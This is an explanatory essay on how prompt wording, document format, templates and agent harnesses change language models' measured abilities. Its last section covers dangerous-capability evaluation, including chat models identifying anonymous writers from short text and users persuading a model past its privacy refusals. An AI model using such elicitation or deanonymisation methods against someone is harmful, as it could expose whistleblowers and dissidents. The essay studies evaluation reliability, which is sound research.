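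If the tuned model rose from 0.58 to nearly the base model's score, instruction tuning would have suppressed the facts rather than erased them. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining may not work if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, because undoing the damage to one fact would not restore the others. Unlearning applies one procedure to a chosen set of facts, so the damage may well follow a common pattern that retraining can reverse. The damage from instruction tuning is a side effect and may be more scattered. The test also works only for independent facts. It can't easily show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because training on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

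## Why would familiar text draw out more ability?

Task demands explain some format gaps, but not the drop in Carlini's chess experiment, where only the plausibility of the earlier moves changed. Something else must make likely text easier to continue well. The model might misidentify the kind of document it is continuing. It might have had too little training on the task or on that kind of answer. Or it might have stored a fact in a way that only some wordings can retrieve.

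### Guessing the kind of document

Pretraining mixes encyclopedias, forum threads and homework answers, usually without labels, so a model has to infer the kind of document from the text so far. If *t* stands for a possible task, the probability of a right answer is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{correct} \mid t)$$

Suppose a model gives a lake's area correctly with probability 0.8 when it is continuing a reference work, and 0.1 when it is continuing anything else, such as a thread of people guessing. If a prompt makes the reference work 90% likely, the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If a prompt makes it 30% likely, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, though the model's knowledge is the same. These figures are for answers sampled at random. The second prompt should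 do less harm if the wrong answers are scattered and we take the most probable answer, or a vote among several samples.

In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that worked examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it a new one. Xie and colleagues formalized a related idea in 2022. According to *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), Xie's team treated text as the product of hidden states and showed that a model can recover the rules linking those states as the number of examples grows without limit. They also assumed that pretraining had taught the model the distribution of text almost perfectly.

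Jiao and colleagues drop that last assumption. In their account, every document begins with a hidden task θ, and a prompt *x* leaves some doubt about which one. "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". They define a prompt's ambiguity as the probability that the task is anything other than the likeliest one, θₓ:

$$A(x) = 1 - q(\theta_x \mid x)$$

They then prove a limit on how far the model's probability for a response *y* can be from the probability it would have if θₓ were certain:

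$$\left|\hat p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x, \theta_x)\right| \le \varepsilon + A(x)$$

Here ε is the error left over from pretraining. The proof again sums over tasks. Each rival task can move the probability of *y* by at most 1, and the rivals' total weight is A(x). In the lake example, the clearer prompt has an ambiguity of 0.1, and 0.73 is within 0.1 of 0.8.

However, the most likely task may not be the one the tester has in mind. With the worse prompt, the most likely task is "anything else", and the theorem guarantees only that accuracy is within 0.3 of 0.1. A clear prompt can still draw out bad answers, for instance if it is clear that the writer is guessing. The theorem also concerns an idealised network, whose width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the document length plus one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and documents of ten tokens, that is about 5 ×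 10⁵¹. The proof therefore shows that next-token training can produce task inference in principle, but it doesn't show that this explains the scores of real models.

This explanation predicts how accuracy should change as examples are added. Examples such as "Isaac Newton was mathematician; Marie Curie was chemist" make a profession the likely continuation for Einstein, and by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds of the intended task. If each example is three times as likely under that task as under its rivals, one example raises a probability of 0.3 to 0.56, two raise it to 0.79 and three to 0.92. Accuracy in the lake example would rise from 0.31 to 0.49, 0.66 and 0.74, but could never exceed 0.8. In the multiple-choice results, cloze scores on CommonsenseQA followed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement coming from a single example.

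Examples in a prompt don't always make the task clear to a model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested models on abstract patterns, using plain prompts with three examples. Adding the chat template raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's score from 84.5% to 91.0% on multiple-choice items made of English words, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on items made of symbols. For a tuned model, correct answers usually appear inside the template, so task inference predicts a gain. It doesn't clearly predict such a large gain on symbols, unless a string of symbols gives the model very little idea of what document it is in. The scoring required an exact match on the next token, so part of the gain may also come from replies that were marked wrong without the template only because of how they began.

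### Practice with the task and the answer

A model can identify a task correctly and still have had little practice at it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted that next-word training would make a model's accuracy depend on how often a task appears in text, how probable the right output is, and how probable the input is. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 mostly mechanical tasks.

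Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular online for hiding spoilers. Decoding it means finding the output with the highest probability given the input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability in two:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

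Only one message fits a given piece of rot-13, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the second shouldn't matter. A network's estimates are never that sharp. In one test, GPT-4 should have decoded a sentence saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the model estimates that the coded text is 20 times as probable if the word is "chanted" as if it is "changed", but that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as probable in ordinary English. Combining the two factors then favors the wrong word by five to one. On sentences built this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the right one.

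The table shows some of GPT-4's results. In the Pig Latin task, GPT-4 had to move the first consonants of each word to the end and add a syllable.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, more probable or common | Accuracy, less probable or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Writing Pig Latin, common and rare variants | 42% | 23% |

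Some effects of task frequency were much larger. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, which is no more complicated. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% with any other shift. Claude 3 also did best at 13 but handled some rare shifts well, so it had probably learned something closer to a general method.

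The prompts described the tasks, so uncertainty about which task to do is unlikely to be the main cause. In the sum over tasks, P(t | prompt) was high but P(correct | t) was low, and more familiar instructions can't make up for that. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's cipher scores substantially, but common shifts and likely messages remained easier. Its errors also fit the Bayesian account. Given a message about a doctor who founded a university, encoded with a shift of ten, GPT-4 produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When a model gets almost nothing from the input, its output depends mostly on which sentences are common, and this favors famous quotations.

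Input probability made little or no difference in most of the tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, where it had a large effect in all five models. McCoy and colleagues had expected this, because a model can apply a procedure to text it has never seen but can't work out a birthday from a name. Testers usually reword the input, and on this evidence, that should help more with remembered facts than with procedures. However, these experiments varied the names and sentences a model had to process, rather than the instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions.

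Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, did reword whole questions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each of a set of school maths problems, ten with more common words and ten with less common ones. They scored a version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

K is the number of words. They kept the highest- and lowest-scoring versions if three annotators agreed that the meaning was unchanged. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher on the common versions for all three main models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 71.54% on the common versions and 63.55% on the less common ones.

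The gain is real, but frequency may not be the cause. The instructions for the rare versions were to use "less common, more complex words", so those problems may simply be harder to read. The frequency score also ignores word order, so a shuffled sentence scores the same as the original. These maths problems come from a public benchmark, so the plain versions may also be closer to text the models had memorised.

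### When models reason first

Later training can weaken these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers still rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task frequency almost disappeared, but many scores were near 100%, which left little room for a difference between common and rare tasks.

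So the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. With less probable messages, it again decoded rot-13 better than a shift of 12. Effort could differ even when accuracy was nearly equal. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

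McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter as the model writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning, favoring the one with the more plausible answer. An anecdote in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits the second idea. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a cipher correctly but kept expressing doubt about its answer because it "does not make sense in English".

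These models are old, and their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The more durable finding is that a test can reveal an effect of frequency only if it is hard enough to cause errors. One format may still be harder for a model that gets everything right in both.

### Facts that work in one direction

Familiar wording can also fail because of the order in which it states a fact, rather than because of the task or rare words. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for some people, and the description always came first for others. When a prompt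 reversed the order, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

The training loss explains much of this. For a sentence that starts with a name, it includes

$$-\log P(\text{name}) - \log P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

and nothing about the probability of the name given the description. Bayes' rule would supply that probability, but the model would have to compare the description's probability under every name it knows. Training on the forward sentence gives it no direct reason to learn such a calculation.

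Changing the loss helps, as it should if the loss is responsible. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, leaving chosen strings such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks. The researchers argue that adding ordinary data won't remove the problem, even at trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear only a few times, always in the same order.

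This limits how much pretraining-like formats can help. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" reads like a sentence from a film guide, but a model that learned the fact in the other direction will still complete it incorrectly. The model that could output that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but not which band first played there, may have had the same problem. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned a fact should write the sentence in both directions. Reasoning may also help if the model can list likely names and check each one in the direction it learned.

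### Does perplexity predict the best prompt?

Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, is a natural measure of familiarity. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested it on base models from the OPT and Bloom families in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They first searched OPT's training data for exact copies of their prompts, but found only nine of 108 for one task, so they used perplexity as a less strict measure. For each task, they expanded a handful of handwritten prompts to roughly 100 or more by paraphrasing them and translating them into other languages and back.

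When sorting news articles by topic, OPT 175B scored 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all versions of the prompt, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. Lower perplexity also went with better word translation in every language tested.

For OPT 175B, though, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was significantly negative in only four of the seven classification tasks. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the model tended to assign *more* probability to the right label when the prompt had higher perplexity, with a correlation of +0.35. Choosing prompts by low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. That gain is useful for a method that needs no labeled examples, but small compared with the 30-point range on the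 news task.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, found no general relationship between accuracy and a prompt's perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, varying one feature at a time, such as tense, mood or a single synonym, and tested five base and instruction-tuned models on six datasets. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.59 for OPT 30B and +0.46 for LLaMA 30B. Rare words sometimes gave better results. Replacing "review" with "commentary" raised the average accuracy of an instruction-tuned OPT 30B model on IMDB from 88.8% to 93.1%, although most of its training instructions for such tasks had used "review".

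The two studies may disagree partly because of their prompts. Automatic paraphrasing and back-translation can produce clumsy sentences, while Leidinger and colleagues wrote short, grammatical ones. Perplexity might separate bad prompts from decent ones without predicting which decent ones work best, much as height predicts basketball success better among the general public than among professionals.

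Perplexity is also a crude measure of familiarity because both studies calculated it over the instruction and the input together. For example, an input might have 40 tokens with an average loss of 4 (the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability). Adding a 5-token instruction with an average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 49. A 15-token instruction with the same average loss gives about 42. The longer instruction looks more familiar only because its tokens make up more of the average.

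Later work supports a weak link at most. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that higher perplexity went with lower accuracy on logic questions in every model it tested. But the overall correlation was −0.09, so perplexity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

### Good formats rarely transfer

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that a prompt format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another. If familiarity decided which formats work, models trained on similar web text should usually do well with the same ones. The researchers kept the words of each prompt and varied punctuation, spacing, capitals and list labels across 53 tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the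 median difference between the best and worst was 7.5 points, and the largest differences exceeded 70. Larger models, extra examples and instruction tuning did not remove these differences.

In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved. It scored 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Both layouts are ordinary, so one was probably not that much less familiar than the other. Because 4.3% is far below chance, the colons probably pushed the model towards a label that was rarely right. The gap may therefore have little to do with how well the model understood the passages.

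The effects of the small changes had no obvious pattern either. Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as chance would predict. Changing the format could even change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

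This counts against familiarity as an explanation for small differences in layout. It is weaker evidence about larger changes, such as replacing a board description with a game record, because Sclar and colleagues never changed the kind of document. Some formats could also be familiar to one model and strange to another because their training data differs, which would make familiarity much harder to judge from outside.

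Newer models may be less fragile. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, took 541 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum number of words, and wrote nine variants of each. GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the originals, but it passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them. A drop this large could occur even if wording had no effect, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Some variants also changed the requirement itself, not just its wording.

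The variants that only rephrased the request are more informative. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, so it must have scored at least 90.4% on each set of rephrasings, which is at most 5.5 points below its score on the original prompts.

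## What counts as familiar text for reasoning models and agents?

Pretraining text usually means text from books and web pages. But developers also train models on worked solutions, chats and records of tool use, and some add this material during pretraining. If a model learned a skill mainly from such data, the format of that data may bring out the skill best, even if it looks nothing like an ordinary document.

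### Base models that expect a bare question

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition maths problems with and without a template. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with a template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time when given only the question.

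The table shows two Qwen2.5-Math models' average accuracy on five sets of maths problems. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's maths template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

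Worked examples are the standard way to show a base model what to do, yet here they did worse than nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. They suspect that the training text joined each question *q* directly to its answer *a*, which would make the loss

$$-\log P(q, a) = -\log P(q) - \log P(a \mid q)$$

Instruction tuning also minimises the last term, but with chat markers added to the text. A model could therefore learn to answer bare questions while its developers still called it a base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic text in their pretraining.

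This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model on text that joined questions with their answers, and it then gained more from reinforcement learning. But they used the R1 template, so the test doesn't show whether training on joined text makes a model do best on questions that have no template.

The zero in the table can't reflect the model's mathematical ability, since the same model solved 69% of one problem set when it saw only the questions. Either the template derailed its replies or the scoring program couldn't find the answers in them. Low scores like this can make later training seem to help more than it did. With the R1 template, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score by 32 points, from 7.9% to about 40%, but that was only about 7 points above its original score on bare questions.

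### Twenty attempts with different sampling

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) reported that base models did much better than their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the prompt contained no worked examples. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version 58.2%. For Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, the scores were 98.9% and 67.6%. Adding eight examples to the prompt cut these gaps to 3.9 and 2.1 points.

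A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, but the two kinds of model made their attempts differently. Each of a base model's attempts started with a different one of its 20 most probable first tokens, then continued with the most probable token at every step. The tuned models sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature *T* changes the relative probability of two tokens *x* and *y* as follows:

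$$\frac{P_T(x)}{P_T(y)} = \left(\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.05, the exponent is 20, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. A tuned model's 20 attempts must have been nearly identical, while the base model had 20 different starts. As in the knowledge probe, a model with less varied answers is at a disadvantage when one right answer is enough.

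The prompts also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, while the base models answered in free text and a small separate model extracted their answers. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B solved 84.8% of the problems, well above the tuned Kimi K2. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at school maths, so the output format or the scoring probably lowered Kimi K2's score.

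The results also depended on the grader. On Math-500, a harder set, the base version of Qwen3 14B led by 10.8 points with one grader and 0.8 with another. Most base models also led on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but the sampling problem applies there too. The MedCalc results for the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B are identical in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

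Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to see how base models do with stronger sampling, and they leave matched sampling to later work. Their results are good evidence that large base models can solve these problems without instruction tuning, but weak evidence that tuning made the models worse at maths.

### An accountant and a dog

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on two tasks that depend on a word the model has not yet produced. In one, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word should be "accountant". In the other, it had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because one dog remains.

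Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters produced "an" slightly more reliably than tuned models of the same size. On the dog task, only tuned models learned to produce "is" reliably. The base models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. But they could not use that number in time to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task is closer to pretraining text, while the second involves maths, which instruction tuning emphasises. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results of two tasks, and they did not measure how often similar sentences occurred in either stage of training.

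Plain completions may favour neither base nor instruction-tuned models on a skill that tuning probably doesn't target. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on stories in which someone moves an object, with or without another character's knowledge. Each model completed a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and whichever of the two locations was more probable counted as its answer. Larger models were more accurate, but instruction tuning did not predict accuracy. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B shared the top score of 74.5%.

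These results fit the idea that a format helps most when it matches the training that taught the skill. So does the earlier finding that tuned models reach the prompting break-even point at smaller sizes. But a matching format doesn't guarantee a good result, since ordinary completions recovered none of the instruction tax on lake areas.

### When the prompt leaves out the labels

Training on a narrow task can make a model's performance depend on one prompt. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a PayPal system that reads about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. On the same 11 cases, with the same weights and scoring program, the system's tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt the system normally uses.

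With the generic prompt, the models produced labels that weren't on the list, such as "delay_release", and the scoring program marked them wrong, even though the tuned model may have judged some of those cases correctly. An untuned Qwen3-32B and a tuned Qwen3-8B also did much worse with the generic prompt, so training on one format can't be the whole cause. Tuning may still have made the problem worse, because the tuned 32B model had the lowest score with the generic prompt and the highest with the usual one. But with only 11 cases, the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 43% to 90%.

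A larger test on 50 cases shows that a prompt can help a lot without being familiar. Khedar and colleagues added a passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%. These models are very unlikely to have trained on PayPal's prompt. Their scores probably rose because the passage explained what the labels meant. When a score jumps after a prompt change, testers should therefore check whether the new prompt also contains more information.

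### Measuring distance from the training format

To measure how far a prompt is from a model's training data, a researcher needs to know what that data contained. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, solved this problem by training models from scratch on letter puzzles. For example, applying rot-13 and then moving the first letter to the end turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The models learned to write out the intermediate step before the answer.

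Zhao and colleagues define a "format alignment score" for a test prompt:

$$S(p_{\text{test}}) = \max_{p \,\in\, \Pi_{\text{train}}} \cos\big(\eta(p),\, \eta(p_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here Π_train is the set of training prompts, and η turns a prompt into a vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score S is the test prompt's cosine similarity to the closest training prompt, and the distance is 1 − S. If the closest training prompt has a cosine of 0.9, the distance is 0.1, no matter how different the others are.

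This definition is precise, but it ignores frequency. A format that occurred once in training counts as much as one that occurred a million times, though GPT-4's results on common and rare ciphers suggest that frequency matters. The score also depends on the choice of η.

The format experiments inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the test puzzles. Accuracy fell as the amount of noise rose, and insertions did the most harm. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations hurt much more than changes to the rest of the prompt, but they also alter the task. Deleting a P from APPL creates a different puzzle, and deleting the name of an operation leaves the model to guess what to do. Changes to the rest of the prompt are closer to rewording.

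Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average loss in testing. With high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test data, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. A format that never occurred in training gives Δ = 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the worst possible loss. The theorem is correct, but for a new format it rules nothing out.

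A procedure that a model has learned may work perfectly on familiar examples and fail on closely related ones. In this study, small models trained from scratch solved every puzzle with familiar combinations of operations, but almost none with a new combination of the same operations. This doesn't show that a model with varied training is equally brittle, because these models had seen only one kind of puzzle and nothing in their training required them to handle others. The failure was also easy to fix, since further training in which about 0.015% of the data used the new combination was enough.

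### Agents and their tools

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to run commands or edit files. A harness is the software that describes the tools to the model, carries out its calls and returns the results. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that a tool call is just text between special markers, in a format the model learned from examples. The harness therefore determines much of the text the model reads, and that text can be similar to what the model was trained on or very different from it.

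Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI hadn't published the tools it used. In public logs from a larger model in the same family, Mavrin saw 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the harness didn't have. He suspected that the models were calling tools from their training, so he ran gpt-oss-20b without tool definitions and recorded what it tried to call. When he asked it to list its tools, it named more than 170, most of them invented. Its actual calls were more reliable evidence and pointed to a handful of real tools.

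With those tools and the model's native message format, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, compared with OpenAI's 60.7%. The larger model had scored 26% in a generic harness, compared with a published 62.4%. This is strong evidence that the generic score was far too low. But Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, and in the 60.4% run he also retried attempts that had run out of space, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

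*Orchard* (2026) tests matching more directly. The researchers trained the same model on records from one harness and tested it in that harness or in another. The model scored 53.5% to 57.9% when the two matched and 19.0% to 28.0% when they didn't. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also found limited transfer. Training in OpenHands, a harness specialised for software work, transferred poorly to another, SWE-agent, but training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

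Less drastic changes have smaller effects. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), an improved set of tools added 4.8 points for a model that had trained with the tools as they developed, and 2.0 points for one that had trained only with the original set. The better tools helped even without matching training, but the gain was about 3 points larger with it.

Some changes to the tools also make a task easier or harder for every model. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a model on simulated household tasks before any training on them. In one harness, a mild change to how the tools were described raised its success rate from 3.3% to 16.5%. Experiments on mismatch therefore need a control model that hasn't been trained on the tasks, or researchers may mistake an awkward set of tools for an unfamiliar one.

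Stronger models may depend less on the harness. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks in different harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the second range covers fewer harnesses and combines two models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness.

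Newer models can also be worse than older ones at using unfamiliar tools. In July 2026, Ronacher found that recent Claude models used the editing tool in Pi, an independent harness, less reliably than older Claude models did. Willison reports that Ronacher suspects Anthropic trained the newer models heavily on the editing tools in its own harness, Claude Code. People outside Anthropic can't easily confirm this, but it would explain why the models' general progress didn't make them better at using Pi's tool.

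A single harness can suit several models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of two models, but that one harness, OpenCode, suited all three of its main models about equally well. Developers can also reduce the problem by varying the training. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on records from six harnesses and many tool-call formats, and found that the variety of formats made it more robust to new ones. A score in one unfamiliar harness is probably a better guide to the ability of a model trained this way than to that of gpt-oss-20b.

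## Can a test miss a dangerous ability because of how it asks?

A misleadingly low score for a dangerous ability could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. This is more serious than a misleadingly low score for software engineering, which may lose the developer some customers. One dangerous ability is identifying the author of an anonymous text, which could expose a whistleblower or a dissident. It makes a good test case because developers have little commercial reason to teach it, so models probably learn it mainly in pretraining.

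### Recognising a writer

The forum post *Truesight*, named after a slang term for this ability, explains why next-token prediction should produce it. An economist and a teenager would continue the same sentence differently, so a model predicts text better if it can infer who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that author *a* wrote text *x* is

$$P(a \mid x) \propto P(x \mid a)\,P(a)$$

P(a), the probability a model gives an author before it reads anything, is higher for famous writers. Suppose it is ten times as high for a famous blogger as for an obscure one, and each paragraph is five times as probable if the obscure blogger wrote it. After one paragraph, the famous blogger is still twice as likely to be the author, but after two, the obscure blogger is 2.5 times as likely.

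In 2024, a safety researcher argued online that tests of chat models would probably miss abilities such as identifying a text's author. The evidence was two anecdotes about base models. When the engineer Eric Drexler used GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, the character it was simulating repeatedly insisted that Drexler had written the text. A Haskell programmer gave a base model two paragraphs of a draft blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her repository of drafts, with her name in the link. Both inferences appeared in open-ended continuations, whereas most tests give a chat model a specific task. The researcher added that training against made-up answers makes chat models reluctant to offer bold guesses.

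By April 2026, a chat model could identify at least one writer from a sample of her text when asked directly. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Claude also named her as the author of a pupil's progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It identified her from the column again when she used Anthropic's programming interface and a friend's computer, so it was not relying on her account details.

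Her wording may have helped. For the film review, she presented the task as a test of how many words a model needs, encouraged Claude to reason at length and told it not to search the web. She needed a stronger prompt for the college essay because Claude was reluctant to identify an applicant. These results are evidence against the prediction that chat-based tests would miss the ability, although someone still had to think to ask.

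Piper's tests provide little evidence about how often the method works on other people. She has published a great deal, and Claude could not identify friends of hers who have published little. Given one friend's chat messages, it named Piper and another member of the same group. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. A reader suggested instead that Claude favours her name because she is known for playing this guessing game with AI models. Giving Claude the same prompt with passages by a hundred other columnists would help settle this, because if the reader is right, Claude should often name Piper for them too.

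Text that the tester has forgotten about can also affect the answer. Another reader tried Piper's passages and kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as the answer, then noticed that his account settings contained a list of writers he liked. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

Repeated trials estimate the success rate better than a single attempt. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages he had written to friends, translated from Finnish, and asked it to identify the writer. In 30 attempts, it named Olli Järviniemi 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and another Finnish writer, Kaj Sotala, 17 times. After only one attempt, he could easily have concluded either that the model could identify him or that it couldn't.

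He also shortened a 500-word essay until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one oddly phrased sentence cut its success from six in 12 attempts to none. He thinks this suggests that the model uses style as well as subject matter. That is plausible, but he was looking for the point where the model failed, so chance may have exaggerated the effect of that sentence. When the text was a single bland sentence about a discussion with the writer's mother, the model most often guessed Scott Alexander, which clearly showed its prior.

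Other reports are similar but no more systematic. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that an agent with internet access could match pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to real people with high precision. The agent extracted clues about identity, searched for candidates and checked them, so the study shows a real threat to privacy but doesn't measure recognition of style alone.

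### Refusal, doubt or inability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, several users repeated these tests and got worse results. One user, whom Opus 4.7 had often identified, found that Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never named him correctly when it did guess. Another needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would try, and the right name was not among its first twenty guesses. Opus 4.7 identified this second writer from the same prompt without refusing. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier identified the same writer from 500 words of a different unpublished post, even without the post's most obvious clues.

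Users disagreed about the cause. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to protect privacy, while others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on some unrelated benchmarks. A change in the training data could have weakened the ability as a side effect. To compare these explanations, it helps to split the success rate in two:

$$P(\text{right name}) = P(\text{guess}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{guess})$$

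Suppose the old model guesses 90% of the time and half of its guesses are right, for a success rate of 45%. If the new model refuses at random and guesses only 40% of the time, its success rate drops to 20%, but half of its guesses are still right. If it refuses only when it is unsure, its guesses should be right more often than before. An actual loss of ability lowers the share of guesses that are right.

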